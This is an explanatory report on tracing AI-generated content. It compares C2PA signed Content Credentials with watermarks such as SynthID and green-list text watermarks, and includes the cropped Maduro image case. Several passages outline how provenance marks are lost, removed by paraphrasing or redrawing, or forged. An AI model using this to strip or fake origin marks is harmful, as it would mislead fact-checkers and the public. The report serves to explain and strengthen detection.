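# Attached Provenance Records and Intrinsic Signals in AI Accountability

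## What it means to trace AI content, models and computing

Provenance means who or what made a thing and what has happened to it since. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word applies to the pictures, sound and text that generative models produce, and also to the models themselves, the software agents that act on people's behalf, and the chips that do the computing. Accountability depends on provenance because a regulator must be able to connect a harmful model to the firm behind it before acting against that firm, and a newsroom must be able to connect a fake photograph to its source before warning readers about it.

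Evidence of provenance comes in two broad forms. One is a record that somebody attaches to the object, such as a signed statement inside an image file or a customs form that accompanies a shipment of chips. The other is a signal in the object itself, such as a pattern hidden in the pixels of an image or a resemblance between the internal parameters of two models. Engineers, companies and critics disagree about how far to rely on either form, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when the people who handle an object do not cooperate.

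### One picture, from generator to repost

On January 3, 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement, an X user with fewer than 100 followers posted an AI-generated picture of Maduro flanked by American soldiers. The Star's *'Never expected this'* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, reports that the user, who goes by Ian Weber, typed a one-line prompt into Nano Banana Pro, an image generator within Google's Gemini. Weber then cropped off the visible Gemini mark and posted the picture, which drew millions of views.

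The file that left Gemini should have carried three marks of origin: the visible logo, the invisible SynthID watermark that Google adds to the pixels of its AI-generated images, and a signed record in the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored alongside the picture). Kohli and Richardson (2025) had announced such records for Nano Banana Pro images six weeks earlier in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Anyone with the original file could have checked the signature, read which company's tool made the picture, and confirmed that against the watermark.

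Cropping removed the logo and changed the file, so any signed record still attached no longer matched the picture. Uploading put the record at further risk. OpenAI, whose images carry the same two kinds of invisible mark, warns in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all strip or break metadata. A screenshot creates a new file without the old one's metadata, but it copies the pixels, so the watermark can survive. After these steps, a checker could probably still establish that Google's AI had generated or edited the picture, but little else about its history.

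The watermark provided most of the evidence that the image was AI-made. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, gave uncropped copies to Gemini, which detected the SynthID watermark. Full Fact, a British fact-checker, had more mixed results. It found several near-identical versions online, some blurrier, some tilted and some with a date in the corner, and Google's reverse image search flagged only some of them as AI-made. Cropping, filters, screenshots or photographing a screen might explain the misses. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Full Fact that significant editing can damage or remove the watermark.

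The remaining evidence for the unflagged copies was their resemblance to flagged ones and any unintended traces left by the generator. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo pointed to odd reflections and textures. Detesia, a German firm that builds deepfake detectors, ran its models on the picture and found "substantial evidence" of AI generation, according to Euronews (2026). Weber's name came from Weber's own posts on X and the interview, which included a screenshot of the prompt, rather than from any of these signals.

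### Attached records and intrinsic signals

An attached record is information about an object's origin or history that accompanies the object but can be separated from it. Examples include the date a camera writes into a photo file and the model card a developer publishes to describe a model. Anyone can edit an ordinary attached record, so more serious schemes add cryptography.

Attached provenance records use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. To create a digital signature, the signer applies a secret key to the hash. Anybody with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains an open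 standard that combines hashes and signatures. Its signed records are called Content Credentials. Each record, called a manifest, contains statements about a file and a hash that ties those statements to the file.

An intrinsic signal is evidence of origin that the object itself carries. A watermark is an intrinsic signal that someone added on purpose, in a form that a matching detector can read. Watermarks here are imperceptible unless described as visible. A natural trace is an intrinsic signal that the generator left as a by-product, such as the odd reflections in Lyu's example. Passive detection means judging from natural traces alone whether AI made something.

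Signatures and watermarks serve nearly opposite purposes. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a signature should break when somebody alters the document, while an AI watermark should stay detectable after considerable alteration. A broken signature is therefore useful because it shows that the document was altered, but nothing is gained when a watermark breaks.

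Content fingerprints fit neither family comfortably. A firm computes a short code from a piece of content and stores it in a database; later, someone computes the code of a copy found online and searches for a match. The firm adds nothing to the content. Fingerprints of this kind normally use a "soft" hash, which stays the same, or nearly so, after minor edits. The code comes from the content, but the evidence of origin sits in the database, and is available only while the firm maintains the database and lets people query it. (Some researchers use "fingerprinting" for something else, the attribution of content to a particular model.)

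### Whose cooperation each method needs

An attached record depends on the cooperation of everyone who handles the content. The generator has to write the record, editing software has to preserve and update it, and the platform has to pass it on. If any of them drops it, out of malice or because its image-resizing code discards metadata, everyone downstream receives the content without it.

The provider adds a watermark when the content is created, and the watermark then travels with the content without anyone's further cooperation. Reading it can still require permission, since the provider often controls the detector. Anthropic adds watermarks to the text its Claude models write, but members of the public cannot yet check for them. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers detection to eligible organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent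 researchers, and to businesses with their own marking duties.

Natural traces need no cooperation, so they are the only option when a model's operator never agreed to mark anything, but they are less reliable. Developers train generative models to produce content statistically similar to human work, and passive detectors look for the differences that remain. Susser and colleagues call this an adversarial relationship between detector and provider, in contrast to the collaborative one in watermarking. Because the designers of a watermark choose its pattern, they can often guarantee how rarely it will appear by chance. That guarantee is harder to make for a passive detector, because a human might happen to write or paint in the way the detector associates with AI.

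Methods that need less cooperation also tend to yield less information. A signed record can list the tool, the date and each edit. A watermark holds much less. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of SynthID Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. That is 17 bytes, which is enough for an identifier but hardly enough for the content's history. A natural trace usually supports only a probability that AI was involved.

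Because tracing depends on cooperation, a check that finds nothing also supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark. Anthropic says text from Claude might show no mark because an older model wrote it, someone paraphrased or translated it, or the passage is too short. Susser and colleagues observe that treating every unsigned picture as suspect makes sense only if human-made content carries records too.

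### What accountability asks

Someone who asks where a picture came from may want to know whether AI was used to make it, which model made it, which person or firm was responsible, or whether what it shows is true. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

A positive test for AI involvement supports the claim that AI processed the content, which may be much weaker than the claim that AI made it. Google has said that SynthID cannot distinguish a wholly generated image from a real one that its AI modified, and text can carry Claude's mark because its human author asked Claude to proofread it.

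Gowal and colleagues stress that even a perfectly reliable detector of AI content would typically leave its specific origin unknown. A watermark can help identify the model if it carries an identifier, called a payload. The payload matters more now that companies share watermarking systems. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026, so a SynthID watermark alone no longer shows that an image came from Google.

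Responsibility is even harder to trace. A signature identifies whoever holds the signing key, and for AI-generated pictures that is normally the company running the generator, not the customer who typed the prompt. Identifying the customer requires account records, which the company may not have kept, or an admission like Weber's.

No method described here can settle whether content is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), states that validated provenance data does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. In the Maduro episode, Weber's picture was synthetic, but US forces really had seized Maduro. The same week, Full Fact checked a video that people were sharing as footage of the American strikes on Venezuela, but it dated from 2024. The caption was false, and AI detectors do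 not examine captions.

### Two errors and four tests

A test gives a false positive when it detects a signal that is absent, and a false negative when it misses one that is present. Such statistical errors are rare when checking a signature, because the check is an exact comparison. A watermark detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other.

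Small error rates matter at the scale of the internet. Suppose a platform scans a million pictures, 10,000 of them watermarked, and its detector finds 95 percent of the watermarked ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The detector will produce 9,500 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would produce 9,900 false flags, more than the correct ones. This is why Gowal and colleagues concentrate on rates far below 1 percent and allow a detector to abstain when the evidence is ambiguous.

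The error rate also depends on what has happened to the content beforehand, and four situations need separate tests.

Accidental loss happens without any intent to hide something, as when a platform compresses a photo or a user converts a file. Casual removal is deliberate but takes no skill, as with Weber's crop or a screenshot taken to get rid of a record. In determined removal, an attacker studies the marking scheme, queries its detector repeatedly, or uses another AI model to redraw the image without the pattern. In forgery, an attacker gives an object a record or watermark that misstates its origin, so that, for example, a real photograph passes for AI output or one firm's product passes for another's.

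*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses two terms for part of this distinction. A "robust" watermark remains detectable after typical innocuous changes, and a "secure" one resists malicious attempts to remove, tamper with or forge it. Gowal and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Let f add the watermark to an image x, let g be the detector, and let τ be an edit. Robustness measures how often g gives the right answer on τ(f(x)) when x and τ are picked at random from ordinary images and everyday edits. Security concerns the worst case, where an attacker chooses the τ most likely to make g fail. A detector can do very well on average and still fail every time against one well-chosen edit, so a high robustness score is weak evidence of security. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult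 and expensive.

In a comparison by Young and colleagues, signed records resist forgery but not removal by platforms, while watermarks resist removal by platforms but not forgery. Neither resists a deliberate removal attack, and the researchers expect advanced adversaries, such as nation states, to be able to undermine both. Successful removal lets the source of a fake go unidentified, whereas successful forgery can put the blame on an uninvolved person.

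### The same contrast for models, agents and chips

Researchers have also applied both kinds of evidence to other objects. For example, NIST notes separate work on watermarking models, which aims to tell from a model's weights (its trained parameters) or outputs whether it is a known model or a slightly altered version of one. The table gives typical examples. The two categories apply less neatly to agents and chips, because a chip does not contain a watermark in quite the sense that an image does.

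| Object | Attached record | Signal built in on purpose | Natural trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Content Credentials in the file | Watermark in pixels, sound or word choice | Odd textures, statistical regularities |
| Model | Model card, license, declared parent model | Watermark trained into the weights or outputs | Similarity between the weights or outputs of two models |
| Agent | Identifier, activity log | Watermark in the text the agent writes | Characteristic patterns of behavior |
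| Chip | Customs form, sales record, owner's statement of location | Secret key built into the hardware | Signal delay over a network, small manufacturing differences |

The importance of each of the four tests varies by row. Most pictures that lose their metadata lose it by accident. For chips and models, the main concern is deliberate deception, because a smuggler of restricted chips has good reason to falsify the customs form, as does a firm that has copied a rival's model to leave that model's name off the model card. A method that copes well with accidental loss may be of little use against deception.

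## The case for signed records

C2PA's members and their supporters in the news industry base their case for signed records on the fact that people can delete them but cannot alter them unnoticed without the signer's secret key.

### What supporters claim

A signature check gives an exact answer and needs no threshold. A validator, the software that checks Content Credentials, recomputes a file's hash and compares it with the signed one. The shortest hash that C2PA permits has 256 bits, so an altered file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching by accident.

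Checking the signature shows exactly whether the file and its record have changed since signing, but nothing more. IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news media, stresses that software reading C2PA data performs no AI check and only extracts what the creator or publisher declared. This can help platforms, because they can label AI content from a declaration made when it was created instead of guessing afterwards. TikTok already labels uploads this way.

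A signed record also names someone who vouches for it, and it can list edits as well as origin. Under C2PA's current rules, the main signature comes from a tool (a camera, an editing program or an AI service). A publisher can add its own name to a picture with an identity statement signed with a second certificate. Validators can check such certificates against IPTC's list of verified news publishers. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, is on the list and signs the video of its daily news.

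The most distinctive argument for signed records is that a camera that signs a photograph at the moment of capture provides positive evidence that it is real, whereas a detector that finds no sign of AI provides only weak evidence. Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony have released cameras that can do this, and Google has added Content Credentials to its Pixel phones. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence. A human rights organization verifies the footage, removes the defender's identity with software that supports Content Credentials, and has a better chance of getting the footage admitted in court.

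### Why signing might gain value over time

Another argument for signing is that better generators do not weaken a signature check, because it does not look for differences between human and AI work. They may weaken passive detectors, since the traces a detector learned from one generation of models may be missing from the next. Retraining can restore accuracy, but the detector's makers have to keep doing it. This expected decline in detection is a prediction based on how developers build generators, not a measured rate.

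Each new camera, editing program or platform that supports signing makes the existing ones more useful, because more pictures arrive with a history that somebody can check. Wider coverage also makes a missing record stronger evidence that a photograph is fake. Suppose a share *c* of genuine photographs reach viewers with a valid camera record, and fakes never do. Finding no record then multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by 1/(1 − *c*). If *c* is 5 percent, the odds hardly change. They double at 50 percent and rise twentyfold at 95 percent, so most of this benefit comes when coverage is already high. Platforms that discard records limit *c*, however many cameras sign their pictures.

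Supporters disagree about whether anyone should draw this inference. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which unsigned media are universally less trusted. Such a system would put footage from a witness whose phone is too old to sign it in the lower tier. Part of the compounding value therefore depends on people being suspicious of unsigned media, which the standard's makers discourage.

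### Inside a manifest

In version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2026). C2PA published this version in January and has since released version 2.4.

Assertions are statements about the file, such as the camera model, an edit or a thumbnail image. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds, and others can define more. A standard manifest must contain at least an actions assertion and a hard binding. The actions assertion lists what the tool did, starting with either "created" or "opened", and can identify an action as the work of AI. The hard binding normally holds a hash of the file, excluding the part that stores the manifest, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. If the signer excludes other parts too, the validator reports it.

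The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each, and names the tool that produced the claim. The tool then signs it. One of the assertions, the hard binding, contains a hash of the file without its manifest. Someone who changes that part of the file must change the hard binding to match, which changes the hard binding's hash, so the claim must change too. The changed claim needs a new signature, which only the holder of the secret key can make.

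A C2PA claim separates assertions the signer created from ones it gathered, perhaps from a user. C2PA attributes only the created ones to the signer. For example, a GPS position in a photo's ordinary metadata does not count as the signer's statement, even if the hash covers it.

A signature shows that the signer held a particular key, and a certificate identifies the key's holder. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, which web browsers also use to check websites. A certificate authority issues and signs the certificate, and a higher authority may have signed that authority's own certificate. The validator follows this chain upward until it reaches an authority on its list of trusted authorities. C2PA maintains one such list, and validators can let users add others.

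Certificates expire, and authorities can revoke them early, for instance if the key is stolen. A manifest can therefore include a trusted time-stamp, in which a separate authority certifies that the signature existed at a given time. The validator checks whether the certificate was valid at that time. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

When someone edits a signed picture, the editing program adds a new manifest and normally keeps the old one. The new manifest lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". A collage can have many ingredients, each with its own history, so the records form something like a family tree.

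C2PA grades the result on three levels. A manifest is *well-formed* if it follows the format's rules. A well-formed manifest is *valid* if its signature matches, the signing date falls within the certificate's lifetime, and the validator has not found the certificate revoked. A valid manifest is *trusted* if the certificate traces back to an authority on one of the validator's lists.

### One picture through the system

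Suppose an AI service generates a picture of a flooded street. The service writes a manifest with a "created" action that identifies the picture as AI-made, adds a hash of the file, signs the claim and obtains a time-stamp. A user then opens the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA and crops it. The program validates the service's manifest and writes a second one, which lists the opening and the crop and records the result of the validation. The second manifest also contains a hash of the cropped file, a reference to the service's manifest and a hash of that manifest. The program signs all this with its own key.

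A validator that receives the cropped file starts with the newest manifest. It traces the program's certificate to a trusted list, checks the timestamp and any revocation information, verifies the signature, and recomputes the hashes of the assertions, the earlier manifest and the file. If every check passes, the viewer learns that the service generated the picture and the program cropped it.

The validator cannot recompute the hash of the uncropped picture, because the file no longer contains that picture. C2PA explains that the viewer relies instead on the editing program's record that the earlier version passed validation when it was added.

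The table shows what happens if someone tampers with the cropped file, assuming it is a JPEG. The codes are those a validator returns under version 2.3.

| Change | What fails | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a pixel, or move the manifests to another picture | The file's hash differs from the one in the hard binding | `assertion.boxesHash.mismatch` |
| Rewrite the program's list of edits | The list's hash differs from the one in the claim | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
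| Rewrite the list and correct its hash in the claim | The signature no longer fits the claim | `claimSignature.mismatch` |
| Rewrite everything and sign with a homemade certificate | The certificate leads to no authority on the lists | `signingCredential.untrusted` |
| Replace the AI service's manifest with another | Its hash differs from the one in the newer manifest | `ingredient.manifest.mismatch` |
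| Delete both manifests | Nothing | None |
| Use a trusted tool to sign a false statement | Nothing | None |

Deleting a file's record doesn't cause a verification failure, because there is no longer a record to check, although a watermark can sometimes lead back to a stored copy of the manifest. Deletion also lets a user start a new history that omits the old one. A user could take a screenshot of the flooded street and open it in the same editing program. The program's new manifest could be valid and trusted, and would accurately show that the program had opened a file without a manifest, but it would not show that the image came from AI.

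C2PA argues that people can still trust a file with a gap in its history because its latest signer implicitly vouches for the earlier changes. This is reasonable when a newspaper has investigated the picture before signing, but much less convincing when the signer is an editing program that has no information about the file's past.

### Who may sign

The reliability of a trusted list depends on the quality of the products whose makers obtain certificates through it. C2PA used to maintain its list internally and unofficially, but a conformance program that opened in 2025 now governs it. The program covers certificate authorities, validators and "generator products", meaning any camera, editor or AI service that creates Content Credentials.

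Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that their product follows the standard. Makers of generator products must also describe how the product creates and stores its keys and how it resists misconfiguration and abuse, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard. Products that pass appear on a public list. Certificate authorities that meet C2PA's policy can join the trust list and issue certificates to those products. The Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the arrangement to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth device certification.

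The program has two assurance levels, which express how confident a viewer can be that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behavior. *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions*, from the certificate vendor SSL.com, associates level 1 with software such as editing tools and AI services. Level 2 requires dedicated hardware to protect the secret key. A validator can read the level from the file, because a version 2.3 manifest contains the certificate, which includes the level. A device may receive a lower level than its model's maximum. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach level 2.

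Secure hardware matters for cameras because a camera without a network connection must sign pictures with a key stored inside it, where its owner or a thief could reach it. An AI service can keep its key on a guarded server and sign each picture there. Anyone who copied a camera's key could make any picture appear to come from that camera. A secure chip makes copying the key much harder because it can sign pictures without releasing the key. An older C2PA document describes keys that only trusted devices and applications can use, some of them embedded during manufacture.

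Working offline also makes a stolen key harder to deal with, because the camera cannot get a trusted time-stamp when it takes the picture. The photographer can add one later, but it proves only that the picture existed by then. If the authority revokes the camera's certificate, a validator can still accept pictures time-stamped before the revocation. Once it has received notice of the revocation, it must reject pictures without time-stamps, including genuine ones. Preventing key theft therefore matters more for a camera than for a service that can time-stamp every picture immediately. Secure hardware does not prevent other faults, as Nikon discovered in 2025 when one of its cameras signed a picture it had not taken.

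### Criticisms of the design

The European Commission commissioned *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), an independent expert study, to help it apply the marking rules in the EU's AI Act. Fritz considers forging a signed record practically infeasible as long as signers manage their keys well, but finds several faults in C2PA's design. C2PA had answered similar criticisms in September 2025, a month before Fritz finished the manuscript.

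C2PA does not require anyone to verify the statements in a manifest, so even a securely signed manifest may contain false information. C2PA presents this as a design choice. A validator reports whether a record is intact and who signed it, and the viewer decides what to believe. Later changes have reduced the problem. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, the official trust list has been for hardware and software signers, and the conformance program now vets the products. A vetted camera is less likely than an anonymous user to misreport how a picture was made, but nobody checks each statement, so a signed record can still be false.

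Fritz objects that signing certificates can be expensive, that an Adobe list of permitted certificates gave one vendor too much control, and that C2PA accepts expired and revoked certificates. C2PA replies that PDF signatures and websites have relied on the same technology for decades, and that any certificate authority meeting its published requirements can now join C2PA's list. A publisher's identity certificate still costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC.

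Version 2.3 meets the objection about expired certificates by requiring a validator to reject a signature if the certificate had expired at the time in the trusted time-stamp or, when there is no usable time-stamp, at the time of checking. Its rules on revocation are weaker. A validator must reject a certificate that it finds revoked, but it need not check online, and it treats a certificate as good if the issuer provides no way to check. C2PA made the online check optional for privacy, because it can reveal which file someone is checking. A validator that skips it may accept a signature made with a stolen key.

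Fritz describes a standard with several layers of data formats, some of which seem to duplicate each other, and a main open-source tool that depends on many outside libraries. Fritz also criticizes C2PA for developing the design largely in private. C2PA replies that it deliberately chose existing formats so that companies could build on tested technology, and that its technical group is open to all members. Letting members take part is not the same as public review, though. C2PA says it has not requested an independent review and knows of two public ones, by NIST and by the US National Security Agency with partner agencies. NIST's was part of a broad survey of methods.

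The standard has grown in later versions. Version 2.3 added live video and plain text, among other things, and runs to 246 pages before the appendices. Wider coverage helps the supporters' argument about growing value, but each addition gives developers more to implement correctly. The conformance program can catch some of their mistakes, but it doesn't make the standard simpler.

According to Fritz, C2PA metadata often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the content, which gives image hosts a reason to remove it. Ten kilobytes adds 0.2 percent to a five-megabyte photograph but 50 percent to a 20-kilobyte thumbnail. C2PA has allowed compressed manifests since version 1.4, released in November 2023, and a manifest can also be stored on a server, outside the file.

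Storing the record outside the file solves the size problem, but Fritz points out that whoever runs the server may see who is checking which content, and that viewers come to depend on that company. C2PA acknowledges that web links in files can "phone home" in this way, so it recommends that validators look for outside manifests but does not require it, which means a validator that does not look will miss the record.

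### SEAL, a simpler rival

Fritz presents the Secure Evidence Attribution Label (SEAL) as an emerging alternative that avoids much of this infrastructure. SEAL adds no complex new file structure. The signer signs the file's existing metadata, and the signature is small. The signer publishes the public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of site names, instead of relying on certificates and a central trust list. A viewer's software looks up the key there and checks the signature itself, without contacting a dedicated server run by the signer or a certificate company.

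This makes signing cheaper and reduces dependence on particular vendors. However, a signer can sign a false statement with SEAL as easily as with C2PA. A valid signature also tells a reader only which domain name is behind it. That is useful if the reader recognizes the domain as a newspaper's, but almost anyone can register an unfamiliar one, and a key in DNS is not evidence that anybody has inspected the camera or software that signed.

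## The case for signals inside the content

Watermark developers try to address the main weakness of signed records, which is that anyone can delete them. If the evidence of origin is in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, anyone who copies the content copies the evidence too.

### What developers claim

Gowal and colleagues designed Google's image watermark to survive routine changes such as compressing, resizing, cropping and filtering. Anthropic says its text watermark stays with a passage when someone pastes it elsewhere, and may survive some editing. A social network can pass on either watermark without supporting the system behind it.

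Developers also stress that checking takes little computation. Gowal and colleagues expect social networks, search engines and collectors of training data to check most of what people share online, so detectors will run orders of magnitude more often than the software that adds the marks. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, the text companion to Fritz's study for the European Commission, explains that text can be checked without the model. The checker needs only the secret key and the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units the model works with.

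A provider could instead store everything its model writes and search it later. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) objects that this raises privacy concerns, because it means keeping and searching every conversation. A database also cannot separate text that only the model would have written from text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in a 2022 lecture. He also argued that most harmful uses of a text model, such as plagiarism, mass propaganda and impersonation, require hiding the model's involvement, so "watermarking would simultaneously attack most misuses". This argument applies only to models whose operators add a watermark.

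### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random draw with one controlled by a secret key. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he describes a pseudorandom function that uses the key and the last few words to give each candidate for the next word a number. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone with it can recalculate them. When several words are equally likely, the software picks the one with the highest number.

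When words have unequal probabilities, the software can pick the word with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the word's probability and *r* is the number between 0 and 1 that the function gives it. Averaged over all possible keys, this method picks each word with probability exactly *p*. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", the software compares 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.32, with 0.7^(1/0.4), about 0.41, and writes "grey". The numbers would differ after other words, but overall the software would still pick "overcast" 60 percent of the time.

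To check a text, the holder of the key recalculates the number for each word and averages them. Somebody writing without the key picks words with high and low numbers equally often, so the average is close to 0.5, whereas it is higher in watermarked text. A prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Each number depends only on a short run of words, so inserting a few words or reordering some sentences spoils only the runs it touches, but having another AI paraphrase the text spoils nearly all of them.

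Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew pi could later work out from the moves where they came from. The method changes only the source of randomness, not the model's probabilities, so the quality of the writing should not suffer. Even so, OpenAI never deployed the scheme. According to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, one of its worries was that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor.

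### SynthID's tournament

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, applies the same principle through a knockout tournament. In the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, the software hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed, which determines several scoring functions. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the software draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities, allowing repeats, and runs three rounds.

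Suppose the seed after "The weather today was cold and" gives these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eight draws form the pairs overcast–grey, overcast–windy, grey–damp and overcast–grey. In the first round, "overcast" beats "grey" in two pairs. The other two pairs are ties, which "windy" and "grey" win by random choice. In the second round, "windy" and "grey" each win against "overcast". In the final, "grey" scores 1 and "windy" scores 0, so the model writes "grey".

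The scores of the winning word are 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. A detector that has the key recalculates the scores of every word in a text and averages them. With *m* rounds and *T* words, and with *s* for the score of word *t* in round *l*, the result is

Score = (1/*mT*) Σₜ Σₗ *s*ₗ(*t*).

Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more, because high scores win matches.

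When two different words meet in the tournament, a randomly chosen key is equally likely to give either the higher score, so the output, averaged over keys, follows the model's own probabilities. Matches of three or more words make the watermark stronger but skew this average, because a word that appears twice in such a match has only one score and so wins less often than it should. Google uses two-word matches in Gemini, its AI assistant.

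If the same four tokens occur again, they produce the same seed, which favors the same next tokens and can push the model into loops. The software therefore switches the watermark off whenever a four-token context has already appeared in the response. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence but uses up some of the randomness in the model's choice of token, so later rounds add less.

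Google tested the effect on quality by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million responses with and without the watermark, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure, but human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other respects. The watermark does make different responses to the same prompt somewhat less varied. The tournament also increased the time a small Google model, Gemma 7B, took per token by 0.57 percent, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

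### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a simpler watermark, which makes the statistics of detection easier to follow. Before choosing each word, the software uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into green and red words, then slightly raises the probability of the green ones. The division changes at every step, so no word is always green. Puccetti describes SynthID-Text as a version of this idea with several green lists in use at once.

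Someone who writes without the key hits green words only by chance. Let *T* be the number of words, *y* the share of the vocabulary that is green and *g* the number of green words in the text. In unmarked text, *g* has a mean of *yT* and a variance of *Ty*(1 − *y*), as *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) sets out. The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above its mean:

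*z* = (*g* − *yT*) / √(*Ty*(1 − *y*)).

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A text with 130 green words has 30 more than expected, so *z* is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 90,000 tries.

Puccetti's study applies a *z* threshold of 4, which corresponds to about one false positive in 30,000 texts, to two real passages about a turtle. The watermarked passage has 72 green tokens out of 100, which gives a *z* of 4.4. The unmarked one has 51 out of 91, for a *z* of 1.15. Dathathri and colleagues reported their main detection results at a much looser false positive rate of 1 percent.

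These probabilities are approximate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the original scheme fixes the size of the green list, so the colors of different words are not quite independent. An exact test requires coloring each word separately.

### Why short, factual and exact text carries little signal

The *z*-score grows with the square root of the text's length. Throughout the table, half the vocabulary is green and 65 percent of the text's words are green. Only the number of words changes.

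| Words | Green words | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 9.5 |

This watermark is hard to tell from chance in a 20-word message, while a 1,000-word essay leaves almost no doubt that the text is watermarked. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content allows for this by exempting text of under 200 tokens from its requirement for an imperceptible watermark, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

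Length helps only where the model has a choice of next word, which researchers measure as entropy. Entropy is high when many words are plausible and zero when only one is. In a single round of SynthID's tournament, the winner's score averages 0.5, as in unmarked text, if the two words drawn are the same. If they differ, the winner has the higher of two random scores, which averages 0.75. With two equally likely words, the draws differ half the time, so the average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99 percent, the draws differ only about 2 percent of the time, and the average falls to 0.505.

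That small change greatly affects how much text a detector needs. With one round, it would need about 256 words of the first kind to reach a *z* of 4, or about 160,000 of the second. More rounds reduce both figures, but they don't help where the model has only one word to choose from.

The watermark has nothing to act on when only one word can come next. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". The same is true after "2 + 2 =". Code usually has to be exact too, so it carries less of a watermark than prose, although the comments programmers write for each other leave more room for choice. When Claude proofreads a text, it writes out the whole corrected version, but nearly every word is copied from the original. Only the corrections involve any choice, and there may be too few of them for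 the watermark to be detectable.

This problem may get worse as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to choose the next word with less randomness (lower entropy), and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. A passage would then carry less evidence than one of the same length from an older model, unless developers find more sensitive detectors.

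### Marking images and sound

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a sentence does, because slight changes to its pixels are invisible. SynthID-Image uses two neural networks, an encoder that adds the watermark to a finished image and a decoder that checks for it.

Google trains the encoder and decoder together. The encoder makes small changes to an image, and the training software then applies a randomly chosen edit, such as a crop, a rotation or heavier compression. The decoder receives edited images with and without the watermark and has to tell which are which. After each mistake, the software adjusts both networks, so the encoder gradually learns patterns that survive the edits and the decoder learns to find them. A limit on visible change keeps the encoder from stamping a large logo on the picture. In the notation used earlier, where *f*(*x*) is the watermarked version of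 image *x*, the perceived difference *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) may not exceed a small value ε.

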